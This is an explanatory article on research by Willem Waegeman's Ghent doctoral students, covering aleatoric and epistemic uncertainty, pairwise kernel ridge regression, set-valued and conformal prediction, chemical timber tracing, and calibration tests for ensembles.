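# Willem Waegeman's doctoral students and their research on uncertainty in machine learning

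## Waegeman's group in Ghent, the two kinds of uncertainty, and Michiel Stock's pairwise learning

Willem Waegeman is a professor at Ghent University in Belgium who works on machine learning, in which programs learn rules from examples and apply them to new cases. Such a program, or model, often returns a probability, such as a 70% chance that a drug binds to a protein. These predictions are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome, and more training data cannot remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited knowledge of the true outcome probabilities, so more data or a better model can reduce it.

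Waegeman and Eyke Hüllermeier, a computer scientist now at LMU Munich, wrote a widely cited introduction to this distinction, whose journal version appeared in 2021. Several of Waegeman's doctoral students later worked on the problems the distinction raises. Others worked on different topics, including Michiel Stock, who studied pairwise learning.

### The group and its theses

Waegeman has worked in Ghent's departments of mathematical modelling since December 2008. His entry on the Flemish research portal, researchportal.be's *Willem Waegeman*, lists a project called "Uncertainty in machine learning" that began in January 2024. His group is called the BioML lab, and much of its work is in biology. Friederike Mey's 2023 thesis was on making chitooligosaccharides, which are short sugar chains, in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Laure Van Den Bulcke's 2024 thesis was on the effects of sand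 extraction in the North Sea.

Some of the group's papers also carry the name of KERMIT, a research unit at Ghent whose name stands for Knowledge Extraction, Representation and Management by means of Intelligent Techniques (Stock, 2025, *KERMIT group structure 2025*). Bernard De Baets, who co-supervised two of the theses in the table below, leads the unit with Stock, who is now an assistant professor.

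On its *Research* page, the lab separates its work on uncertainty from its work on what it calls multi-target prediction. Multi-target prediction covers problems in which a model must predict many related things at once, including pairwise learning. The uncertainty line began with a narrower question, how to make the best decision from a model's probabilities, and later took in the aleatoric–epistemic distinction and several ways of predicting sets and intervals. Of the researchers in the table, Stock and Dimitris Iliadis belong to the multi-target line and the other four to the uncertainty line.

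| Researcher | Doctoral thesis | Year | Supervisors besides Waegeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michiel Stock | *Exact and Efficient Algorithms for Pairwise Learning* | 2017 | not listed by the lab |
| Thomas Mortier | *Efficient algorithms for set-valued prediction in classification* | 2023 | Krzysztof Dembczyński |
| Dimitris Iliadis | *Automated multi-target prediction with two-branch neural networks* | 2023 | Bernard De Baets |
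| Nicolas Dewolf | *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification …* | 2024 | Bernard De Baets |
| Mira Jürgens | no defence on record as of early 2026 | – | – |
| Sebastián Jiménez | in progress | – | – |

The dates and supervisors for Mortier, Iliadis and Dewolf come from the BioML lab's *Lab News*. Its earliest report of a defence is from January 2023, after Stock's, but De Baets and Waegeman both co-wrote the main papers on his thesis subject. The lab's *Team* page lists Jürgens and Jiménez as current members. Jiménez is the most recent of the six to join. Waegeman (2025), in *Are Ensembles and BNN faithfully representing epistemic uncertainty?*, introduced him as a new PhD student in February 2025, after he had written a master's thesis in the same group on telling the two uncertainties apart. The group has also taught the subject at a workshop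 in Ghent in February 2023, a tutorial at the ECML/PKDD conference in Turin later that year and another tutorial at the Arctic University of Norway in 2025.

### What the 2021 framework distinguishes

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2019. It compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for the coin. They could learn the word's meaning from a dictionary, but no amount of reading would help them predict the toss.

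The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a system can do something other than answer. A classifier that can decline to answer, for example, may pass a case to a doctor. More labelled examples help little where the outcome is close to random, so a system that can request them should do so elsewhere. If a system must always answer, the difference may not matter in practice, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that Bayesian statisticians often make this argument.

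The formal version starts from the true probabilities of the outcomes for a given input, p(y | x). Even someone who knew these probabilities could not say which outcome will occur, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A learner does not know the probabilities, and picks a rule from a family of candidates, such as all straight-line boundaries between two classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of epistemic uncertainty here. *Model uncertainty* arises because the family may not contain the ideal rule, and *approximation uncertainty* arises because the learner may have too little data to find the best rule within the family.

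In practice, most methods deal only with approximation uncertainty. Measuring model uncertainty would require saying how likely each of many possible families is to be the right one, which the authors do not consider feasible. They argue that one can more or less ignore model uncertainty for very flexible models such as deep neural networks, because the family is so large that it contains something close to the ideal rule. Approximation uncertainty then tends to be high, especially when data is sparse.

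Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on which features are measured. Suppose two classes overlap when only one feature of each object is measured, so that the class of an object in the overlap looks random. A second feature may separate the classes completely, in which case the apparently irreducible noise came from a missing measurement. But a model with more features needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two notions make sense only relative to a fixed setting: the features, the possible outcomes, the family of rules and the process that generates the data. This is a limitation, because a figure for "irreducible" uncertainty depends on how the problem is described as well as on the world.

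A model cannot express epistemic uncertainty with a single probability distribution over the outcomes, called a *first-order prediction*. For example, if one observer knows that a coin is fair and another knows nothing about its bias and considers every bias equally likely, both assign heads a probability of one half. The second observer gets this number by averaging over all the biases, and the average doesn't show that the bias is unknown.

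A *second-order distribution*, which is a probability distribution over first-order predictions, keeps that difference. For the coin, it is a curve over all possible biases from 0 to 1. The curve is a single spike for the observer who knows the coin and flat for the one who does not. Bayesian methods produce such a distribution by updating a prior belief over the candidate rules with the data. An approximation that takes less computation is to train an *ensemble* of several models for the same task and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

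A *credal set* is a convex set of probability distributions with no weights attached, so it does not indicate which members are more likely. Convex means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider sets arguably better suited to representing ignorance. Probabilities must add up to one, so making one candidate more plausible always makes others less so, whereas a candidate can be added to a set without this effect. They also report a serious objection from Lassiter (2020) that a learner starting with the set of all possible priors will keep essentially the same set after seeing data, because the most extreme priors stay extreme. Credal sets therefore need assumptions too, and their advantage in representing ignorance honestly is smaller than it first appears.

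### Putting numbers on the two parts

The most common way to measure the two uncertainties uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit the split itself to Depeweg and colleagues (2018). For an ensemble it reads

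total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the ensemble members' entropies. It represents the aleatoric part, because only randomness in the outcome is left once the model is fixed. The remainder is the mutual information, which represents the epistemic part and measures how much one would learn about which model is right by seeing the outcome.

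Suppose two models give a patient probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of having a disease. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits of the total are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic. Now suppose both models predict 0.5 for a second patient. The total is still 1 bit, but each prediction's entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. More data might well help with the first patient, but the calculation gives no reason to expect that it would help with the second.

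That reading depends on the models being trustworthy. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object that the expected entropy averages over the learner's own, possibly mistaken beliefs, so any epistemic uncertainty also distorts the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. They also show that mutual information is not highest for a learner that considers every probability equally likely. That learner scores about 0.28 bits, while one that treats the outcome as already fixed, but gives both possibilities equal weight, scores a full bit.

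Hüllermeier co-authored that critique, and he and Waegeman had already raised part of this concern in their 2021 introduction, where they warned that it is "not at all obvious" how to quantify the epistemic part of a second-order distribution. Researchers have kept looking for alternatives, for instance in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024).

Credal sets have the same difficulty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two ways of splitting a credal set's uncertainty, both of which use the highest entropy in the set as the total. For the set of all disease probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, that total is 1 bit. One method takes the difference between the highest and lowest entropy as the epistemic part, which gives 0.53 bits, the same as for the two-model ensemble. The other uses a generalised Hartley measure, which reflects how many outcomes remain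 possible. With two outcomes, this measure equals the width of the interval, so the epistemic part is 0.8 bits.

The ensemble and the entropy gap also agree only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen here. If the models instead predict 0.1 and 0.5, mutual information falls to 0.15 bits, but the gap for the corresponding credal set stays at 0.53 because entropy within the set still ranges from 0.47 to 1. Two groups could therefore report quite different amounts of epistemic uncertainty for the same pair of models without either making an error.

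### A joint framework with older roots

Hüllermeier and Waegeman had published together since at least 2012, and Hüllermeier, then at Paderborn University, was the first author of their introduction. The record therefore does not support describing the work as a Ghent idea that Munich later took up. The two also wrote a paper with Stock, *Enzyme annotation using conditional ranking algorithms* (2014), which belongs to the lab's other line of work.

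The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty predates Hüllermeier and Waegeman's work. In their introduction, they cite Senge and colleagues, who in *Reliable classification* (2014) proposed a way to quantify both uncertainties and tried it on medical decisions. In 1983, Yager had already separated "conflict" from "non-specificity", which Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat as direct counterparts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their contribution was largely to bring these scattered ideas into one vocabulary for machine learning.

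### Michiel Stock and predictions for pairs

Stock did his doctorate at Ghent between 2012 and 2017, before the introduction existed, and worked on a different problem, *pairwise learning*, in which a model predicts a value for a pair of objects, such as whether a given drug binds to a given protein. The same drug or protein appears in many pairs, so the examples are not independent, although most statistical methods assume they are.

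His main tool was two-step kernel ridge regression. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two objects are, and ridge regression fits a function to data while penalising complicated solutions. Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Pairwise Learning Using Kernel Ridge Regression*, first predict how a new drug would interact with every known protein, judging by similar drugs. They then treat those predictions as data and run a second regression across the proteins. The two steps collapse into one formula:

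A = (K + λ₁I)⁻¹ Y (G + λ₂I)⁻¹

f(u, v) = k(u)ᵀ A g(v)

Y is the table of known interactions, with a row per drug and a column per protein. K holds the similarities among the known drugs, and G holds those among the known proteins. The vector k(u) holds the similarities of drug u to the known drugs, and g(v) holds those of protein v to the known proteins. I is the identity matrix, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty on each side. The result is the same whether one starts with the drugs or the proteins.

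With 1,000 drugs and 1,000 proteins there are a million pairs. Solving the problem directly would require a system of a million equations, with a similarity matrix of a trillion entries. The two-step formula needs two systems of 1,000 equations each. Since the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, the formula takes far less computation than the direct solution. However, Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2018) show in *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* that an older method, Kronecker kernel ridge regression, needs the same order of computation as the two-step formula when the table has no gaps.

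The two-step method is faster to test than the older Kronecker method. To test a model, researchers hide part of the table, predict the hidden values and compare them with the real ones. Stock and his co-authors found formulas that give the two-step method's predictions for the hidden values without retraining. On a dataset of drugs and G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of cell-surface proteins, a full test on pairs with both members new took 3.2 seconds with the two-step method and over two hours with the Kronecker method.

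How well the model scores depends heavily on which data are hidden for testing. If a single cell of the table is missing, the model can still use other results for the same drug and the same protein. If a whole row or column is missing, it has only similar drugs or similar proteins to go on for that side of the pair, and if both are missing, it must rely on similarity for both sides. Stock and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks an interacting pair above a non-interacting one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two-step method reached 0.97 for missing cells, 0.95 for new proteins, 0.85 for new drugs and 0.77 when both were new. They averaged the AUC somewhat differently for new drugs or new proteins than for the other two tests, so the small gap between 0.97 and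 0.95 means little. The drop from 0.97 to 0.77 is meaningful because both figures pool all pairs in the same way. A company that tested its model on missing cells would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works when both the drug and the protein are new.

In the 2021 framework, much of that fall looks epistemic, since the true interactions are the same and only the available information has shrunk. But the method returns only one number for each pair, with no second-order distribution or credal set to represent this uncertainty. Adding an uncertainty estimate would not have been a large mathematical step. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss, has the same formula for its average prediction as ordinary kernel ridge regression, but it also gives a variance, which one can in principle divide into noise and lack of knowledge.

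Stock's later work moved further towards biology. According to his summary in *Maximum Entropy*, he spent a couple of years after his doctorate on networks of interacting species, and by 2022 he was focusing on stochastic modelling and operations research for synthetic biology. In *Research*, Stock says his part of KERMIT now concentrates on plant growth and synthetic biology, with tools such as evolutionary computing. No source shows him using the aleatoric–epistemic distinction in this later work. KERMIT's mission includes "decision-making under uncertainty", but that phrase covers far more than the two kinds of uncertainty.

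## Thomas Mortier and Nicolas Dewolf: predicting sets of labels and intervals

Stock's method returns one number for each pair, no matter how little data supports it. Thomas Mortier and Nicolas Dewolf studied models that can make less precise predictions when uncertainty is high. Mortier worked on classification, where the prediction can be a set of labels, such as three possible diseases. Dewolf worked mainly on regression, where it can be an interval, such as a hospital stay of four to seven days.

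### How many labels to return

A list of three candidate diseases can help a doctor, while a list of three hundred cannot. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient set-valued prediction in multi-class classification*, express this trade-off as a utility, which is a score for each possible answer. A set earns 0 if it misses the true label. If it contains the true label it earns g(s), where s is the number of labels in the set and g falls as s grows. The best set is the one with the highest expected utility:

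expected utility = g(s) × total probability of the labels in the set

Suppose a classifier gives four labels the probabilities 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The table shows the expected utility of predicting the one, two, three or four most probable labels under three choices of g.

| Labels in the set | Total probability | g = 1/s | g = 1.6/s − 0.6/s² | g = 26/(s + 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | **0.500** | 0.500 | 0.500 |
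| 2 | 0.85 | 0.425 | **0.5525** | 0.819 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.443 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.363 | **0.897** |

Under g = 1/s, predicting one label has a higher expected utility than predicting two (0.50 versus 0.425). The next utility sets g(2) to 0.65, which makes two labels better than one (0.5525 versus 0.50). The last utility barely penalises large sets, so the best set contains all four labels. The classifier's probabilities are the same in every column, so the size of the set depends on both the uncertainty and the user's tolerance for large sets.

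The choice g(s) = 1/s is useless in practice because it makes the expected utility of a set equal to the average probability of its labels. That average can't exceed the highest probability in the set, so predicting the single most probable label is always at least as good as predicting a larger set. Mortier and colleagues conclude that g(s) should be greater than 1/s for every set of two or more labels.

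### Finding the best set quickly

Four labels form 15 non-empty sets, and twenty labels form more than a million. Checking them all is unnecessary, because g(s) is the same for every set of a given size. The best set of two labels is therefore the two most probable labels, the best set of three is the three most probable, and so on, which leaves only K sets to compare when there are K labels.

The search can often stop earlier still. For most utilities in the literature, once adding a label lowers the expected utility, adding more labels cannot raise it again. Mortier and colleagues prove this for any decreasing g that satisfies

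1/g(s+1) ≤ ½ [1/g(s) + 1/g(s+2)]

In the middle utility column above, the search can stop at three labels, since 0.443 is below 0.5525.

What remains is the cost of computing the probabilities. The exact algorithm computes all K of them and sorts them. Mortier and colleagues also offer two faster algorithms:

- **Graph search.** In many classifiers each label has its own list of weights, and its probability rises as those weights match the input more closely. The algorithm links labels with similar weights in a graph and looks for the best matches, first among a few labels and then among more. It can miss a probable label.
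- **Tree search.** The labels are the leaves of a tree, and a label's probability is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. The algorithm always opens the most probable node next, so it reaches the labels in order of probability and usually ignores most of the tree. It needs a classifier trained on the tree.

They used eleven datasets, from MNIST with 10 handwritten digits to LSHTC1 with 12,166 text categories. The table gives the time per prediction on the five datasets they used for timing, with utility out of 100 in brackets. Utility here is F1, for which g(s) = 2/(s + 1).

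| Dataset | Labels | Exact | Graph search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI.BIN (objects) | 1,000 | 4.9 ms (96.4) | 2.6 ms (96.2) | 0.28 ms (93.5) |
| Bacteria | 2,659 | 3.8 ms (94.6) | 1.8 ms (93.2) | 0.26 ms (94.5) |
| Proteins | 3,485 | 13.5 ms (83.9) | 11.0 ms (69.8) | 0.24 ms (81.2) |
| DMOZ (text) | 11,939 | 55.0 ms (40.9) | 2.7 ms (40.1) | 10.9 ms (22.8) |
| LSHTC1 (text) | 12,166 | 46.1 ms (42.8) | 8.3 ms (42.3) | 0.52 ms (41.0) |

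Tree search was the fastest on every dataset except DMOZ, and it cut training time on LSHTC1 from about 20 hours to about nine minutes. However, it depends on a good tree. The results for bacteria, proteins and LSHTC1 use a ready-made hierarchy, but ALOI.BIN and DMOZ had none, so the researchers built one from the data. On DMOZ, using this tree reduced utility by almost half. Graph search usually came close to the exact algorithm, but scored 14 points lower on proteins.

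Mortier and colleagues also compared the exact algorithm with simpler rules under four utilities: F1, F5 (the last column of the first table), 1.6/s − 0.6/s² and 2.2/s − 1.2/s². On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object, the exact algorithm scored 89.1 under F5, compared with 81.5 for always returning the single most probable label and 85.6 for adding labels until their total probability passed a tuned threshold. Under F1, the exact algorithm beat the single label by only 0.6 points.

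On DMOZ, the "optimal" set scored 39.8 under F5, well below the 53.5 from always returning the five most probable labels. The set is optimal only if the probabilities are right. The paper's appendix shows that the utility lost through wrong probabilities is at most twice the sum of their absolute errors, which allows a large loss when the probabilities are far off. Poor probabilities are the most likely explanation for the DMOZ result, since the top label was correct only 40% of the time.

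### Labels arranged in a tree

Experts often arrange labels in a hierarchy, such as species within genera within families. Many methods can predict only a single node of this tree, such as one genus. These predictions are easy to understand, but they work badly when the candidate labels belong to different branches, because the smallest node that contains them all may be close to the root.

In *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity*, Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) let a predicted set combine a few nodes of the hierarchy instead of using only one. They define the *representation complexity* of a set as the smallest number of non-overlapping nodes that make up exactly that set. "France or the Netherlands" has a complexity of two, however many districts the two countries contain. The user chooses a maximum number of nodes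 r and a maximum number of labels k, and the algorithm finds the most probable set within both limits.

One of their examples is a photograph of the greater periwinkle, *Vinca major*, which the classifier mistook for a columbine. With one node and at most five species, the predicted set contained only the columbine. With two nodes, it also contained two species of periwinkle, including the correct one.

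The photograph comes from PlantCLEF 2015, a dataset of 1,000 plant species. Sets of at most five species contained the true one for 52% of the images with one node, 62% with two, 67% with three and 72% with no limit on nodes. Some of this gain comes from larger sets, since the average size grew from 2.1 species with one node to 3.9 with three. But size does not explain all of it, because when the researchers allowed one node to hold up to ten species, the average set had 4.2 species and still contained the true one only 55% of the time.

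The node limit makes the search harder, because the best set is no longer the top of the ranked list. On Caltech-256, with three nodes and at most five labels, trying every allowed set took 4.3 seconds per image. A standard solver for integer optimisation took 0.0085 seconds, and a search that works down the tree took 0.001. The tree search again needs a classifier trained on the hierarchy. This classifier was less accurate than one trained without it on these photographs (66% against 76%), but more accurate on bacteria (80% against 59%), where the hierarchy is a biological taxonomy.

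### Conformal prediction

None of these methods promises how often the set will contain the true label. *Conformal prediction* does. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and keep N other labelled examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score. One common score adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranked list down to and including the true label.
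3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here 1 − α is the target rate. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, this is the 90th score.
4. For a new input, compute the same score for every label and return the labels at or below the threshold.

In the four-label example the scores are 0.50, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.90 would return two labels.

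The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong, but a poor classifier returns larger sets.

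Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, extend this guarantee to labels arranged in a tree. Their single-node algorithm starts at the most probable label and moves up towards the root until the node's total probability reaches the threshold. Their multi-node algorithm goes through the labels from most to least probable and, after each one, finds the smallest set that contains all the labels so far and can be represented with at most r nodes. Each set must also contain the previous one, because the guarantee requires sets that only grow as the threshold rises.

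Both algorithms adjust the scores by a random amount. Without this adjustment, if more than a tenth of the calibration examples require climbing to the root, the threshold for 90% becomes 1 and the algorithms return the whole tree for nearly every new input. This happened with the plant photographs, where the single-node version without randomness returned 999 of the 1,000 species on average.

With randomness, the coverage was between 89.9% and 90.1% on all six datasets, against a target of 90%. The average set sizes differed far more. The last column shows results for a standard conformal method that does not use the tree.

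| Dataset | Labels | One node | Up to three nodes | No node limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Mouse brain cells | 93 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Caltech-101 (photographs) | 97 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| DBpedia (text) | 219 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 256 | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (photographs) | 1,000 | 520.9 | 389.7 | 44.1 |

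Allowing three nodes recovers most of what the restriction to one node loses on the smaller problems, but not on the plants, where the average answer contains 390 species, too many to be of much use. Mortier and colleagues point to the shallow hierarchy, which has only species, genus and family levels. Three nodes can still help a lot with individual images. For one photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, the single-node answer was all 1,000 species, while the three-node answer was three similar-looking species, including the right one.

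In the plant results, the single-node algorithm's larger sets contained the true species more often than its smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.34. Coverage can therefore average 90% even though the smaller sets, which look more confident, miss the true species more than one time in ten.

### Dewolf's intervals

Dewolf studied this problem for numerical predictions. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman first compared four families of methods in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021). Bayesian methods derive an interval from a probability distribution over outcomes. Ensemble methods use the spread of several models' predictions, and direct methods train a model to output the ends of the interval. Conformal methods calibrate their intervals on held-out data. They measured how often the intervals contained the true value and also their average width, because an interval can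 always contain the true value if it is too wide to be useful.

Performance varied widely between datasets. Dewolf and colleagues attribute this to assumptions that some datasets violate, such as that the data follow a normal distribution. Conformal calibration corrected the coverage of methods that did poorly without it.

Prediction intervals from an ensemble can be too narrow. One basic way to build a 90% interval is to take the average prediction plus or minus 1.65 times the standard deviation of the members' predictions. Suppose the members agree closely on 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while real outcomes range from 7 to 13. The interval runs from about 9.8 to 10.2 and misses most outcomes, because it reflects the models' disagreement but ignores the noise in the outcome. Conformal calibration instead sets the interval's width using the size of the errors on held-out examples.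 If 90% of those errors are below 2.7, the interval becomes 7.3 to 12.7.

This repair works only on average. Suppose intervals are right 95% of the time for the 90% of patients who are easy cases, and 45% of the time for the 10% who are hard cases. Overall coverage is then exactly 90%, even though the intervals for hard cases are wrong 55% of the time.

Dewolf's doctoral thesis, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), moves from guaranteeing coverage on average to guaranteeing it for subgroups. The most direct solution is Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each subgroup separately. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), on which part of the thesis builds, explains that this method guarantees coverage within every subgroup as long as the examples in each one are exchangeable, meaning that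 their order carries no information.

Separate guarantees for each subgroup require a lot of data. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration examples in a subgroup for the threshold to be finite, and a 99% guarantee needs 99. A problem with thousands of labels will rarely have that many examples for each label. In the last main chapter, Dewolf therefore explores a compromise in which similar subgroups are clustered and share their calibration data. Dewolf also adopts Mortier's representation complexity there to choose between sets of equal size.

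### What a large set does not reveal

A large set or a wide interval doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. In the earlier two-model example, both patients had an average disease probability of 0.5, so with g(2) = 0.65 the best answer for each is the set "disease or no disease", even though the models disagreed about only one patient.

Mortier and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2021 paper, where they write that they consider only aleatoric uncertainty, because they build the set from the estimated class probabilities. But estimated probabilities can also be spread out because the classifier saw too few examples, so a set may be large for epistemic reasons. The method therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their bound on lost utility does not help to separate the two, since computing it for a given patient would require the true probabilities.

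The paper lists richer descriptions of uncertainty as future work, but the 2022 and 2025 papers on label trees still start from a single probability distribution. Conformal calibration makes the sets larger when the probabilities are poor, but it still does not identify the inputs for which more data would help.

### Tracing timber

Mortier did use the distinction in an applied study. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the UK and the EU banned direct imports of wood products from Russia and Belarus, which gave traders a reason to misstate where their timber came from. In *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024) tried to check claims about origin from the chemistry of the wood. They used 929 samples of birch, beech, pine and oak from twelve countries, with 20 measurements per sample. The measurements were ratios of stable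 isotopes, which vary with climate and latitude, and amounts of trace elements, which reflect the soil.

They trained a Gaussian process for each measurement to estimate values at unsampled places from nearby samples. Each process gives an expected value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) at every point x on a grid of roughly 25 km. Citing Hüllermeier and Waegeman, they interpret this variance as the sum of an aleatoric part, from natural variation in the wood, and an epistemic part, from limited sampling.

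To check a claimed origin, they compare the sample's measurements y with the predictions at each point in the claimed area:

S(x) = Σ (yⱼ − μⱼ(x))² / σⱼ²(x)

The test rejects the claim only if S(x) is too large at every point. Where samples are scarce, epistemic uncertainty is high. The variance is then large and S(x) is small, so the test is less likely to reject the claim, whether or not the trader is honest.

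The researchers evaluated this test on birch. It rejected 40% of false claims about the country of origin and wrongly rejected about 4% of true ones. When the claim named a plot of 0.25 by 0.25 degrees, it rejected 60% of false claims, but also 10% of true ones, twice the intended 5%. For birch from Russia, it rejected 59% of false country claims and 82% of false plot claims, based on only 24 samples. The test does best when the true and claimed origins are far apart, and often fails to distinguish neighbouring countries such as Ukraine and Romania.

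The same models can also estimate an origin when none has been claimed. The average error was 179 km for beech, 211 km for oak, 217 km for pine and 229 km for birch. For birch, using isotopes without the trace elements gave an error of 349 km.

Mortier and colleagues also drew regions that should contain the true origin 95% of the time. The regions contained it 92% of the time for birch, 91% for beech and oak, and 84% for pine, even though the average beech region covered 230,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Romania. Conformal calibration can correct this kind of shortfall in Dewolf's regression work. Applying it here would require care, because the researchers collected trees in groups of three from the same area, and neighbouring trees are not independent examples.

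The study also maps where the models are most uncertain, to guide the collection of more samples. The maps show total variance. Each Gaussian process uses one noise level for the whole map, so the differences between places come from the epistemic part of the variance. In general, total variance would be a poor guide because it also includes the aleatoric part.

Collecting more samples is not always possible, for instance during a war. *Chemical timber tracing* (Truszkowski, Boeschoten, Mortier et al., 2026) therefore combines data from several kinds of tree, so that samples of one can fill gaps in the data on another. The model predicts the harvest location accurately even in areas with no samples of the tree in question, as long as other kinds have been sampled there. Where data on every kind of tree were available, the model performed about as well as separate models.

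## Testing whether a set of models contains a calibrated prediction

An ensemble can represent epistemic uncertainty separately, unlike Mortier's methods for predicting sets of labels, because its members' predictions span a credal set, which contains every weighted average of them. If ten models' predictions of a patient's risk of a disease range from 20% to 35%, the credal set is that range. It should contain the true risk, but researchers can observe only whether the patient has the disease, not the risk itself.

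Mortier and later Mira Jürgens worked on this problem with Hüllermeier and Viktor Bengs at LMU Munich. Ordinary data cannot be used to determine whether a set contains the true probabilities. Their two papers therefore test whether the set contains a calibrated prediction, which is a weaker condition.

### What calibration can show

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies observed when it predicts them. The two papers use three versions of this idea, from weakest to strongest. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox.

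- **Confidence calibration** concerns only the most probable label. Among all photographs whose top label has a probability of 0.7, that label should be right 70% of the time.
- **Classwise calibration** concerns each label separately. Among all photographs with a probability of 0.2 for dog, 20% should show dogs.
- **Calibration in distribution** concerns the whole list. Among all photographs with exactly the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, 70% should show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes.

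In symbols, the strongest version requires, for every label k and every list of probabilities s that the model f can return,

P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = sₖ

The true probabilities are calibrated in all three senses, so if no prediction in the set is calibrated, the set cannot contain the true probabilities for every input. However, a set can contain a calibrated prediction without containing the true probabilities. Suppose half of all patients have a 90% risk and the other half a 10% risk. A model that gives everyone the base rate of 50% is calibrated, but it does not help a doctor tell the two groups apart. If one model always predicts 40% and another always predicts 60%, their credal set contains this calibrated prediction but not any patient's true risk.

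### The 2023 test

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, test the null hypothesis that some fixed weighted average of the M members is calibrated:

p(x) = λ₁p₁(x) + … + λ_M p_M(x)

The weights λ are at least zero, add up to one, and stay the same for every input x. There are infinitely many such weighted averages, so the usual corrections for running many tests do not work. The researchers instead look for the average with the smallest calibration error and check whether even that error is too large to be due to chance.

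For real data they measure the error by sorting predictions into bins. For confidence calibration, the bins group predictions with similar top probabilities, and the error is

ECE = Σ (share of examples in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average top probability in the bin|

A bin with 30% of the examples, an average top probability of 0.8 and an accuracy of 70% adds 0.03. The test then has five steps:

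1. Choose weights at random and draw a new sample of inputs, with replacement, from data kept aside for the test.
2. Draw an artificial label for each input from the weighted average's own probabilities, which makes that average calibrated by construction.
3. Compute the calibration error, and repeat the first three steps 100 times to see how large the error gets by chance.
4. Return to the real labels and search for the weights with the smallest error. The search uses COBYLA, an optimiser that needs no derivatives, because binning makes the error jump as the weights change.
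5. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if this smallest error exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones. The p-value is the share of simulated errors at least as large as the real one.

The researchers first tried the test on 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 100 examples, ten classes and ten models. With the binned error, the false alarm rate was mostly below the chosen level. A kernel-based error produced too many false alarms, so the researchers did not use it on real data.

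They used ten combinations of real dataset and network design. Four image datasets had two designs each, and the bacteria and protein datasets from Mortier's earlier work had one each. For each combination, they tested a single network and three ensembles. A *deep ensemble* consists of ten networks trained from different random starting points. A *dropout network* is one network that makes ten predictions, each with a random share of its units switched off. The table shows how often the test rejected calibration.

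| Model | Confidence calibration | Classwise calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dropout, 10% of units off | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropout, 60% of units off | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Mortier and colleagues conclude that sets built from deep networks are often not calibrated. For deep ensembles, the result depends on which kind of calibration is tested. Passing the weaker test, for confidence calibration, is also little evidence that a model predicts well. One dropout network passed it on the CIFAR-10 photographs although its top label was right only 30% of the time.

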